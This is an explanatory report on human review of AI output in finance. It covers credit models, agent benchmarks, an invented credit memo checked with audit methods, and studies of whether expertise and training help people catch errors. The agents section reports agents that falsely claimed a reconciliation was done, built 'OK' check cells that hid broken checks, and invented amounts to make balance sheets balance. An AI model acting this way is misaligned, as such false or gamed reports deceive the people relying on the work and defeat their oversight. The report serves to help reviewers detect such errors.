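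A validator detects drift by comparing scores with results across many loans and finding, for example, that borrowers with a predicted default rate of 2% are defaulting at 5%. Signs such as missed first payments can give the lender an earlier warning. A loan officer cannot see drift in a single application but can help by reporting a run of well-scored borrowers who soon get into difficulty.

An unfamiliar case can get an inaccurate score even when conditions are stable. A model trained mostly on shops that trade all year will still score an ice-cream business that applies in January with almost no cash. Most such models return a score even if their training data included nothing similar. The officer needs to know which borrowers the training data covered and should assess the others by hand.

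Some variables stand in for protected traits, such as ethnicity or sex. A lender can remove ethnicity from its model and still discriminate if it keeps postcodes, because people from some ethnic groups are concentrated in certain areas. The FSB notes that lenders now apply AI to large volumes of financial and behavioural data, which gives a model many more possible stand-ins. Patel's report on AI risk in finance, *It's still not magic*, points out that AI's ability to find patterns can bring overlooked people into the financial system or identify those who are easiest to leave behind.

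An officer can test a suspicious score by changing only the postcode and running the model again. This shows whether the postcode directly affects the score, but it can miss a combination of other variables that carries the same information. The lender also needs to compare approvals and later defaults between groups of applicants, so a reviewer with only one file can raise the concern but usually cannot settle it.

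### Agents

An agent uses the result of one step in the next, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. If an agent takes 50 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete all 50 correctly only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, and agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the figure is only illustrative. *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on accounting problems also dropped noticeably as the chain of reasoning grew longer.

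One task set by Poeltl and colleagues required a company forecast for each of 3,653 days. If an agent fails to deduct a $100 expense on one day, the cash balance will be wrong on every later day. It therefore makes sense to check an agent's work from the beginning, including which files it chose, which period it used and what opening balance it entered.

An agent may also report success when it has not done the job. Benchek and colleagues asked agents to check how a company had recorded costs it pays on behalf of clients. Muse Spark 1.1 replied that the two balances agreed, that its comparisons with other records passed, and that only three labels, covering $2,950, needed correcting. It had missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees that the company had recorded as its own expenses. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document that authorised the company to recover the money. The two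 balances agreed because both were zero, and comparing two records can't reveal a cost that is missing from both.

The log of the agent's actions is better evidence than its final message. A reviewer who knew which documents governed the costs could have seen from the log that the agent never opened one of them.

Checks that an agent builds into its own work also need checking. In dozens of the workbooks that Poeltl and colleagues examined, a summary cell displayed "OK" although some of the underlying checks were broken. One such cell counted the word "FAIL", so it missed checks that had crashed and displayed an error code. A reviewer can test a summary cell by entering a deliberate mistake in a copy of the workbook and seeing whether the "OK" changes. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found in *FrontierFinance* that agents had made some balance sheets balance by inserting implausible,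 made-up amounts. To find these, the reviewer has to check whether the balancing amounts have a source.

### Fluency, confidence scores and explanations

A language model writes true and false sentences by the same process and with the same polish. Patel warns that the output can be "useful, confident, and wrong at the same time". A reviewer therefore can't treat good writing as evidence of accuracy, whereas in a junior analyst's memo it is some evidence that the analyst took care over the facts.

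The meaning of a confidence score depends on what the tool measured. A program that extracts data from scanned accounts might give 99% confidence to a revenue figure of 4,210 because the print was clear, even though it took the figure from last year's column. That score measures only how well the program read the digits. A language model can also write "95% confident" in its answer, but it generates those words the same way it generates the rest of the text.

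A confidence score is useful if the firm has compared it with actual results on the same task and with the same version of the tool. About nine in ten outputs marked 90% should be correct. Even then, about one in ten will be wrong, and the reviewer can't tell from the score which ones they are.

Explanations have similar limits. When a language model explains how it reached an answer, it generates more text, which may not describe the calculation that produced the answer and may only be a plausible justification written afterwards. The explanation can still help the reviewer because it contains specific claims to check, such as which page a figure came from. Software that explains a predictive model usually estimates how much each input moved the score. It might correctly show that a short credit history lowered an applicant's score, but this doesn't show that the applicant is a bad risk.

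A second model used to check the first can also make mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues found that a model grading financial spreadsheets consistently gave AI-built ones higher marks than human experts did, even with a detailed marking scheme. Poeltl and colleagues' grader did much better, agreeing with experts on 96.4% of its decisions about 12 workbooks. However, they had given it narrow, carefully tested questions, and it still missed 11.1% of the faults that the experts found.

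### How current models score on financial tasks

Early financial benchmarks mostly tested whether a model could find or calculate a number from a company's filings. GPT-4-Turbo had mixed results on one of them, FinanceBench, according to *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026). In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) consider that kind of task largely solved. Their benchmark, which is separate from Krumdick's of the same name, uses questions that investment analysts might ask, and about a third still involve extracting data, mostly from filings. Models score much lower on newer benchmarks, which set harder tasks.

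| Source | Tasks | Best general-purpose model | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garre and colleagues | 70 questions about workbooks, 10 of them in finance or insurance | Gemini 4 Argon, 38.3% | Attempts that met every requirement |
| Poeltl and colleagues | 101 financial spreadsheets to build | GPT-6 Astra, 16% | Spreadsheets with correct answers that also met nearly all the quality requirements |
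| Benchek and colleagues | 160 bookkeeping and month-end tasks | Claude Fable 5, 56.4% | Requirements met, with partial credit |
| Zhang and colleagues | 220 investment research questions | Claude Fable 5, 49.2% | Requirements met, with partial credit |

The scores are not comparable with each other. The 16% is low partly because a spreadsheet could fail for its layout, such as when nobody could extend its timeline without rebuilding it. When graded only on whether its answers were correct, the best agent passed 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45% of the hardest ones.

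These results probably exaggerate how often the tools fail in everyday work. The professionals who wrote the questions for Garre and colleagues started from work that AI models had already got wrong, and Benchek and colleagues selected tasks on which three earlier models had scored badly. Zhang and colleagues work for Samaya AI, whose system came first in their test with 56.0%, so an independent repeat would be welcome. That system met 80% of the essential requirements on the easiest third of the questions and 37% on the hardest third. A reviewer should expect a tool's performance to vary by a similar amount within a day's work, although its writing will be equally good throughout.

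The typical errors matter more to a reviewer than the averages. Poeltl and colleagues traced 44% of the wrong spreadsheets to misread instructions. For example, one agent paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Another 28% came from poor professional judgement, such as comparing a profit that included other income with a budget that excluded it. In the bookkeeping tests, the best models usually found the right documents but misapplied them. Claude Fable 5 treated a manager's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Every number in that entry could match its source, so a reviewer needs financial knowledge to catch the error.

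Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how much an error would cost. A model can lose one mark for omitting a label and the same for misplacing $23,500. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises benchmarks for not measuring how prone models are to catastrophic errors.

### Why this knowledge expires

In April 2026, Krumdick and colleagues reported that human experts scored 77.2% on ten financial models, against 70.9% for GPT-5.4 and 61.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both developers have since released newer models, so the comparison is out of date. In Garre and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a course that taught staff the older model's weaknesses would need rewriting.

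A reviewer needs to know the product, the model inside it, its settings and which documents it can search, because the model's name alone doesn't identify the version. The firm needs to tell reviewers when any of these changes. Poeltl and colleagues found that the share of acceptable spreadsheets changed drastically when they ran the same model in a different product, although the accuracy of the numbers was fairly stable. The versions built into Excel more often left out notes and sources that a reviewer would need. Benchek and colleagues, who graded only the final written answer, found that changing the surrounding software made little difference on average.

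Upgrading an AI tool can change the kinds of errors it makes as well as the number. Among the stronger agents that Poeltl and colleagues tested, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the wrong spreadsheets, and faults in building or delivering them caused 13%. Among the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. A reviewer who had learned to look for broken formulas would find far fewer of them after moving to a stronger tool, and might check less carefully even though the remaining errors were harder to see.

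## What financial knowledge lets a reviewer see that an output is wrong?

When every figure in an output matches its source but the conclusion is still wrong, only a reviewer who knows the financial subject will see the error. Auditors start with an advantage because their job has always been to judge figures that somebody else prepared. They developed their methods for company accounts, but most of those methods also work on AI output.

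### An invented credit memo

In this invented example, a bank lends to a chain of shops, and an AI tool drafts the annual credit memo. The memo reports £8.1m of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of the cash a business generates before it pays its lenders. Debt service, the year's interest and loan repayments, is £4.0m, so EBITDA covers it 2.03 times. The loan agreement requires cover of at least 1.50, so the memo recommends renewing the loan. According to the memo, clause 22.4 of the agreement gives the borrower 60 days to correct any breach of this requirement.

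The memo contains three errors, and the borrower has in fact breached the agreement. A reviewer could find two of the three and still approve the renewal.

### The independent expectation

An independent expectation is the reviewer's own estimate of the answer, formed before looking at the tool's output. Auditors compare such estimates with a company's figures in what they call substantive analytical procedures. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), the UK audit regulator's edition of the international standard, requires an auditor to:

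1. decide whether this kind of check suits the figure in question;
2. judge whether the data behind the estimate are reliable;
3. make the estimate, and consider whether it is precise enough to reveal an error that matters;
4. decide how large a difference to accept without investigating.

If the company's figure differs by more than that, the auditor asks management why and looks for evidence that supports the answer.

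It makes sense to complete all four steps before looking at the output, because a reviewer who has seen the figure can usually think of a reason for it, and one who has seen the difference may be tempted to choose a tolerance just wide enough to cover it. In 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, proposed to ban a related mistake called "circular auditing". The PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures* describes this as building an expectation from the company's own figure. A reviewer who reads "£8.1m" and then asks whether it sounds about right is doing much the same thing with the tool's figure.

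The PCAOB's *AS 2305*, the American standard now in force, lists several sources for the estimate: earlier periods adjusted for known changes, budgets, relationships between figures in the same accounts, industry data and non-financial information. *Analytical procedures*, a guide from the accountancy body ACCA, suggests using floor area to estimate sales for a chain of shops. The PCAOB notes that monthly estimates generally work better than annual ones, and estimates for each location usually work better than one for the whole company. An annual total can look right because an overstatement in one shop cancels an understatement in another.

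The tolerated difference can be an amount or a percentage, and under the FRC standard it shrinks as the risk of a serious error grows. In August the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international standards, proposed a revision. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian consultation paper, explains that the tolerance could no longer exceed "performance materiality". Auditors set this limit below the smallest total error they think would matter to a reader of the accounts, because several small errors can add up to a large one.

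The Center for Audit Quality, which lobbies for American auditors, objected to a similar cap in the 2024 proposal. In the letter on its *PCAOB Substantive Analytical Procedures Proposal* (2024) page, it asked the regulator to remove the maximum and stressed the role of professional judgement. In November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* did not list the proposal among its current projects. A bank reviewing a credit memo can avoid most of this argument because the tolerance should clearly be smaller than an error that would change the lending decision.

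Suppose the reviewer of the invented memo knows that last year's EBITDA was £7.9m and that sales and costs have both grown by 3% since then. The reviewer expects about £8.1m and decides to accept a difference of up to £0.3m. The memo's figure passes this check but is still wrong, because last year's figure contained the same mistake. This is why the second step, judging the data behind the estimate, comes before making the estimate.

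When a figure fails the check and the reviewer asks the tool to explain it, the reviewer should ordinarily corroborate the explanation with other evidence, as the PCAOB tells auditors to do with management's explanations.

### Tracing and reconciling

To trace a claim, the reviewer follows it back to its source document. In the invented example, the reviewer opens the loan agreement and finds that clause 22 ends at 22.3, so there is no clause 22.4. Anyone with a copy of the agreement could have found this, but a lender would also see why it matters. If the borrower has no time to correct a missed requirement, the bank might be able to demand immediate repayment.

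Tracing works less well for the interest figure. The memo's debt service consists of £2.5m in repayments and £1.5m in interest. A hurried reviewer who searches the accounts for £1.5m will find it on the line marked "interest" and may not notice that it is in last year's column.

Reconciling means checking that two figures agree when they should. Accounting has many such pairs because its records are linked. A company's assets equal its liabilities plus the owners' equity. Its cash at the start of the year, plus receipts and minus payments, equals its cash at the end. Similarly, opening debt plus new borrowing minus repayments should equal closing debt, apart from items such as exchange-rate movements.

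The bank's own record shows that the borrower paid £4.5m in the year, but the memo shows £4.0m. The repayments match, so the missing £0.5m must be interest, and this year's column shows interest of £2.0m. Using the £4.5m figure, cover falls from 2.03 to 1.80.

A reconciliation is useful only if the two figures come from separate sources. The bank's payment record is good evidence because the tool did not use it. If the reviewer had compared the memo with a spreadsheet the tool built from the same wrong column, the totals would have matched.

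At this point the reviewer has found and corrected an invented clause and a wrong figure, and cover is still comfortably above 1.50, so many people would sign.

### Comparing with earlier years and other companies

A sudden change from last year, or a large gap between a company and its competitors, gives a reviewer something to investigate. But *Analytical Procedures*, from Kenya's accountancy institute ICPAK, warns that people may accept a general explanation for a trend without investigating further, and that ratios are comparable only if everyone calculated them on the same basis.

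The second warning applies to the shops. EBITDA of £8.1m looks normal beside last year's £7.9m, but both figures are adjusted. The borrower spent £1.8m this year on what its accounts label "restructuring", and the memo added this back to profit as a one-off cost. Companies often do this, and it is reasonable when the cost really is a one-off, because a lender wants to know what the business will earn in a normal year.

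An experienced credit analyst distrusts add-backs and would list them for several years. Last year the borrower added back a similar amount for "store closures", and the year before it was "property exit costs". The analyst would see that the chain closes a few failing shops every year, which makes the expense a normal part of its business, whereas a generalist might see three unrelated items. Without this year's add-back, EBITDA is £6.3m and cover is 1.40, which means the borrower has breached its agreement.

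Rules for listed companies support the analyst's instinct, although they don't govern a private loan. The law firm Pillsbury explains that in American filings, a company may not remove a cost from a performance measure as "non-recurring" if a similar one arose in the previous two years. Deloitte's *Appendix G — Compliance and Disclosure Interpretations* reprints a stricter answer from staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who treat an operating expense as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, requires the labels on adjusted figures to be meaningful and not misleading (*Labels used on APMs*, 2017).

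The analyst also has to check how the loan agreement defines EBITDA. In this example, it lets the borrower add back only costs that are unlikely to recur. If it expressly let the borrower add back the cost of closing shops, the borrower would have met the requirement with cover of 1.80, even though the business had no more cash. The bank's problem would then be a badly written agreement.

### Varying an assumption

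A reviewer can also change one assumption and see whether the conclusion survives. This table shows the cover with each error present or corrected:

| | Debt service £4.0m (wrong) | Debt service £4.5m (right) |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA £8.1m (wrong) | 2.03 | 1.80 |
| EBITDA £6.3m (right) | 1.58 | 1.40 |

Correcting only one of the two errors leaves the borrower above 1.50, so a specialist who rejected the add-back but trusted the interest figure would also have approved the loan.

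The reviewer can also use the calculation to decide what to check first. With debt service of £4.5m, the borrower needs EBITDA of £6.75m, so the memo's figure can fall by £1.35m before the borrower is in breach. The add-back is £1.8m, which is more than that margin. The recommendation therefore depends on whether that cost will recur, and the reviewer should settle this before checking smaller items. With the wrong debt service, the margin appeared to be £2.1m, so the add-back seemed not to matter.

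Changing an assumption in a spreadsheet also tests whether the model works. If the reviewer raises the interest rate and the forecast interest bill stays the same, a person or tool has probably entered a number where there should be a formula.

### Asking what is missing

To find an omission, the reviewer needs an idea of what a complete answer would contain. A lender reviewing a chain of shops would expect to read about rents, lease end dates, any loans from other banks, and several years of add-backs. The reviewer should write this list before opening the memo, for the same reason that the independent expectation should come first.

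A reviewer can also use numbers to find omissions. The PCAOB gives the example of estimating a company's sales from its production records or selling space. If ten shops of similar size and trade usually sell £2m each and the tool reports total sales of £18m, it may have left out a shop.

The international proposals described by the AUASB would also bar auditors from designing their work in a way that favours evidence that agrees with the accounts or excludes evidence that contradicts them.

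These methods offer little protection against a determined fraudster. The PCAOB says that analytical procedures alone are poorly suited to detecting fraud, because managers who override their company's controls can alter the relationships an auditor is examining. If the borrower forged its accounts, the tool would copy the forged figures into the memo, and the reviewer's comparison with last year might show nothing wrong.

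### What reviewers need to know in different jobs

The methods for checking output are much the same throughout finance, but a reviewer has to know the particular job to tell which figures should agree or what a normal result looks like. The errors below are hypothetical, and in each case the numbers match their sources.

**Lending.** A lender needs to know the terms of the loan agreement, where the borrower's cash comes from, when it arrives, and who else has a claim on the borrower's assets. Suppose a memo on a toy wholesaler reports debt of £2m at 31 December, and the audited accounts confirm the figure. The debt is low because the wholesaler has just collected the money from its Christmas sales. In October, when its warehouse was full of unsold toys, it owed £9m. A lender would ask for monthly figures before deciding how much the business can safely borrow.

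**Accounting and audit.** An accountant needs to know when a company may record income, which costs belong to which period, and whether an item is an asset or an expense. Suppose a travel agency sells £10m of holidays on behalf of tour operators and keeps £1m in commission. The tool records revenue of £10m and costs of £9m. The profit is correct, the bank receipts match and the books balance. However, if the agency never controls the holidays it sells, its revenue is only the £1m commission, and the tool has recorded ten times the correct amount.

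**Anti-money-laundering.** An investigator has to know how criminals disguise the origin of money, what is normal for this type of customer, and what staff may not reveal to someone under suspicion. Say a customer pays in £400,000, and an AI agent recommends closing the alert because the money came from the customer's own account at another bank. The agent attaches a genuine statement from that account, but the statement shows only where the money was last held. An investigator would ask for proof of how the customer got the money, perhaps by selling a house. Patel notes that a bank's monitoring system has only that bank's data, so rereading the file more carefully would not show how the customer got the money.

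**Investment research and advice.** An analyst needs to know how companies and funds calculate the figures they publish. A tool might report that a fund returned 8% a year while its benchmark index returned 7%. Both numbers are accurate, but the fund's includes dividends and the index's does not. If dividends were worth 2 percentage points a year, the index really returned about 9%, and the fund did worse than the market. The SEC staff guidance *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* warns that an adjusted profit figure can mislead if it leaves out one-off charges but keeps one-off gains. An adviser must also know the client, since even a good fund is unsuitable for money the client needs for a house deposit next year.

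**Insurance pricing and claims.** Someone who prices insurance needs to know how long claims take to arrive and how their cost grows. A tool might find that injury claims from 2025 have cost 45% of that year's premiums, against 70% for 2022, and recommend cutting prices. But some people injured in 2025 have not claimed yet, and others are still waiting for a settlement. An actuary would check what the 2022 claims had cost at the same stage. If that was also 45%, there has been no improvement. Claims handlers need to know the policy wording in detail, because a policy may cover a burst pipe but exclude a slow leak, even when the damaged floor looks the same.

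### Can someone check work they could not do?

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it, so firms may not need reviewers who could do the whole task unaided. Running a payroll means dealing with tax, pensions, and people who join or leave. But the FRC standard notes that if a company has a known number of employees on fixed pay, an auditor can use those two facts to estimate the total very accurately. An auditor can similarly estimate the total rent from a block of flats by multiplying the number of flats by the rent and allowing for empty ones. The standard accepts that this can replace detailed checks, as long as the auditor verifies the rents and vacancies.

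Rejecting an output can take less skill than producing one, because a single serious error is enough to reject it. A reviewer who finds that a memo cites a clause 22.4 that does not exist can send the memo back without knowing how to write a better one.

Accepting an output is harder, because the reviewer is vouching that everything in it is right and that nothing important is missing. To be sure that a summary of a 200-page contract leaves out nothing important, someone has to read the contract and recognise what matters. Quick estimates are also weaker evidence for some figures than for others. Under the FRC standard, a comparison of profit margins is less persuasive evidence of a company's revenue than the rent calculation is of a landlord's. The PCAOB considers analytical procedures such as these unlikely to be sufficient on their own where there is a significant risk of a serious misstatement.

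I think the useful distinction is whether a check exists that does not require the same judgement as the task.

A reviewer can check the payroll with a multiplication that requires no knowledge of tax. There is no similarly simple check for the add-back, because the reviewer has to decide whether the cost is a one-off, which is the hardest part of writing the memo.

On this view, a reviewer does not need to be able to produce the whole output. A retired lender who could never build the spreadsheet might review the memo very well, while a spreadsheet expert who has never lent money would probably stop checking at 1.80. A reasonable minimum is that the reviewer can work out from the source documents alone roughly what the answer should be and which judgements it depends on. Experiments are needed to test whether people who can do this catch more errors.

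A firm that splits checking between a generalist and a credit specialist might save the specialist's time by sending on only the difficult parts, but then the generalist has to recognise them. A written rule can help, such as one that sends every adjusted profit figure to the specialist, however ordinary it looks. It will not cover difficulties that nobody foresaw when writing it.

The cost of expert review may determine whether a tool is worth using for a task. Patel warns that if a human has to check everything, much of the efficiency gain disappears. Checking a payroll total takes minutes, so the tool still saves time. When a tool summarizes a long contract in which any clause could change the decision, the firm needs a reviewer who could have written the summary, and must give that person time to read the contract.

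## Do expertise and training help people catch AI errors?

Job experience seems to help people catch AI errors, but even very experienced professionals miss many. General courses about AI have helped less. Practice at spotting one particular tool's mistakes looks more promising, although researchers have tested it mainly on pictures and hardly at all on financial documents.

Most of the relevant experiments come from medicine. A doctor who sees a computer's suggested diagnosis is in much the same position as a loan officer who sees a suggested credit grade. Researchers can also choose medical cases where they already know the right answer. However, financial reviewers may find factual errors easier to catch, because they can check the accounts, while doctors usually have no comparable record to check a diagnosis against.

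Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether people catch errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. Of the 5,264 diagnoses they made with its help, 82.2% confirmed a correct diagnosis, 9.1% corrected one they had got wrong alone, and 8.7% were wrong. The result is good, but a pathologist who accepted everything the AI suggested might have scored nearly as well. The more informative experiments deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often they reject it.

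In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants and gave some of them a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of those working without GPT-4 found the right answer, compared with about 70% of those who used it without training. Among those who used it and also had a short training session on it, about 60% found the right answer.

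In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do well when the people were already better than the AI. Both results predate today's models, but the second result still gives firms a reason to choose reviewers who know the subject.

### Experience in the job

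The most direct evidence from finance is about bookkeeping. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) surveyed 277 accountants and studied hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. Accountants who adopted generative AI supported 55% more clients a week. According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants stepped in when the software reported low confidence, while junior accountants were more likely to accept its entries even when it had flagged them as uncertain. The juniors also gained less from the tool. In a passage quoted by CFO Dive, the researchers say that less experienced accountants may also under-use good suggestions.

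This study covers real work, but experience can't be randomly assigned, so other differences could help explain the seniors' advantage. For example, they may have had more authority to change an entry or more time to look at it. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) notes that nearly all the accountants in the survey used the partner company's software, so their opinions may be more favorable than those of accountants in general. The seniors' advantage also depended partly on a warning from the software, which a tool doesn't give when it is confident in a wrong answer.

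In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists no such warning. They asked the radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk, and showed them a category supposedly suggested by AI for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
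|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. That group had only five people, so its exact accuracy is uncertain. All three experience groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right.

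The task is similar to grading a loan, because both involve choosing a category from mixed evidence. It is less like checking a number in a memo against the accounts, which a careful junior employee with the right page might do as well as anyone.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), trained pathology experts worked with and without AI, and with and without time pressure. Here too, professional experience seemed to reduce reliance on the tool. The experts relied on it more when they felt more confident in their decisions with AI, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the review went well.

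Experienced people can also reject an AI tool's advice when they should follow it. In 2022 Commerford and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when the same evidence came from a human specialist. If the AI was right, their distrust left the accounts less accurate. The experiment predates the spread of language models, and auditors who use them every day may feel differently now.

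### Bankers and biased recommendations

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested professionals on a different kind of error, discrimination. They asked about 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not it was biased.

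The Commission's researchers have described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers largely ignored the AI, whereas EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow either version. Both descriptions can be true. Someone choosing between two candidates by tossing a coin would agree with the AI half the time, so 55% agreement would mean that the advice had little influence. The participants tended to accept recommendations that suited their leanings.

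The professionals brought their own biases to the decision, and these did not cancel out the machine's biases. Trusting the machine too much therefore doesn't explain their failure. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

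The lending half of this experiment applies to finance more directly than any of the medical studies, but it does not show that bankers would miss a false figure. Training loan officers to spot bias one file at a time would probably fail, because finding bias usually requires comparing groups of applicants.

Few experiments so far have asked loan officers or analysts to find errors planted in a language model's work. For now, the case for subject-matter competence in finance rests on Choi and Xie's study of accountants, the medical results, and the fact that people without that competence can't detect some errors.

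### Courses in AI literacy

AI literacy training may well help people use AI tools, but it has not reliably stopped them from following bad advice. MIT Sloan, writing about the accounting study, considers such training necessary for accountants to work well with AI.

In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

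The physicians who saw only correct recommendations scored 84.9%, while those who saw the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the bad advice lowered scores on the cases with errors by about 28 points.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But the physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of sensible training, so a firm should not expect a one-hour video to protect its credit analysts any better. Financial reviewers would have a better chance of catching errors if they had the documents and the time to check the tool's claims.

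Training may also make people too sure of themselves. Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points better than a comparable group without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

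This is a correlation, and people rated their own AI literacy in a questionnaire. Somebody who overrates their knowledge of AI might also overrate their test score, so the result doesn't show that a good course causes overconfidence. The test questions also had little to do with finance. But banks often ask staff to rate their own AI skills, and on this evidence they shouldn't use those ratings to choose reviewers.

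Using a tool repeatedly is not enough either. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine also reported that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it. The participants were solving laboratory problems, and a professional with relevant knowledge might learn faster. Walter would use human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in that setting, which is a stricter requirement than most current regulation imposes.

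### Warnings

Warnings are easy to display, which probably explains why so many AI tools have them, but they may make people reject good answers along with bad ones.

In 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways of making people more careful, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain parts of an answer. Their 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then with a language model's advice. The interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, participants became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

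For a financial firm, this trade-off depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose it produces 100 credit memos, of which 95 are correct. If a warning makes reviewers send back one correct memo in ten, they will recheck nine or ten good memos for no benefit. This might be worthwhile if the warning also helps them catch two more of the five bad memos and a bad loan is expensive, but it probably isn't worthwhile for summaries of news articles.

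The wording of a reminder seems to affect how much people check. In an experiment on shortlisting job applicants, telling people that the system could make errors led them to check more of the underlying information, but reminding them that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more tended to choose better applicants. A bank that makes its reviewers tick a box saying "I am accountable for this decision" may be using the less effective message.

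### Explanations and citations

Many AI tools explain their answers, which can weaken the effect of training by making wrong answers more convincing. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in a randomised study that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. A loan officer trained to check the explanation could similarly accept a bad score if the explanation makes it seem reasonable.

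The evidence on citations is mixed, although they should work better because a reviewer can open them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. They also rated whether each source the model cited supported its answer. A supporting citation raised the chance that a physician who was wrong would switch to the model's right answer from 34% to 77%. It also lowered the chance that a physician who was right would resist the model's wrong answer from 92% to 35%.

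Physicians who already had the right answer gave it up about two-thirds of the time when a wrong one came with a citation they found convincing. These ratings were not assigned at random, and a physician who was already leaning towards the model's answer may have judged its source more generously. A supporting citation gained 43 percentage points when the model was right and the physician wrong, and lost 57 when the reverse was true. By a rough calculation, it would therefore do more good than harm only if the model was right in more than 57% of such disagreements. Current tools may often pass that mark on routine questions, but they may not on the difficult ones, for which a firm most needs a reviewer.

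A 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues had a more encouraging result. The 308 participants, who were answering factual questions, relied less on the model's wrong answers when it provided sources. The results may differ because looking up a fact is easier than deciding whether a medical article supports a diagnosis. Financial staff do both kinds of checking. A reviewer can quickly see that an annual report gives a different revenue figure, but may need years of experience to see that a market study doesn't support a borrower's sales forecast. Telling staff to "check the sources" prepares them only for the first kind of check.

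### Practice with feedback

Training works best when it shows people specific mistakes and lets them practise. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues taught people when to rely on an AI system by showing them examples of situations where it was reliable or unreliable and giving them feedback on their choices. When the task was to find traffic lights in blurred pictures, this training improved accuracy by about 5% without slowing people down. It was less effective when people answered written questions with ChatGPT's help. Credit memos resemble the second task more than the first, so the training may also be less effective for staff who check them.

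A 2025 study of AI-generated faces found a larger effect. Gray and colleagues gave some participants about five minutes of training on common flaws, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. Among people with ordinary face-recognition skills, trained participants identified 51% of the fake faces and untrained participants identified 31%. Among people with exceptional face-recognition skills, the figures were 64% and 41%.

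Training helped both groups by a similar amount, and the skilled group stayed ahead, so training added to expertise without replacing it. Judging faces is very different from checking financial work, and this training will be of little use once developers fix flaws such as extra teeth. But financial tools also have recurring flaws that staff could learn to spot in a few minutes, such as taking a figure from the wrong year's column. Errors of judgement, such as treating a regular cost as a one-off, would take longer to teach because they have no visible sign.

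### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Auditors form an independent expectation before they look at a company's figure. There is weaker experimental support than one might expect for having reviewers of AI do the same.

*AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and others gave their own diagnosis before seeing it. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who decided first scored 82%, and clinicians using ordinary resources scored 75%. The difference between 85% and 82% was small enough to be chance. The AI alone scored 90%, so anything that made clinicians stick to their own view was likely to make them miss some correct answers.

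The trial measured average accuracy with a tool that was usually right. It was not designed to test how people handle wrong advice, which is when an independent answer matters most. But having an independent answer isn't enough to make people keep it. The 46 physicians in the citation study had also answered the questions alone, and many still abandoned a correct answer when the model cited a source.

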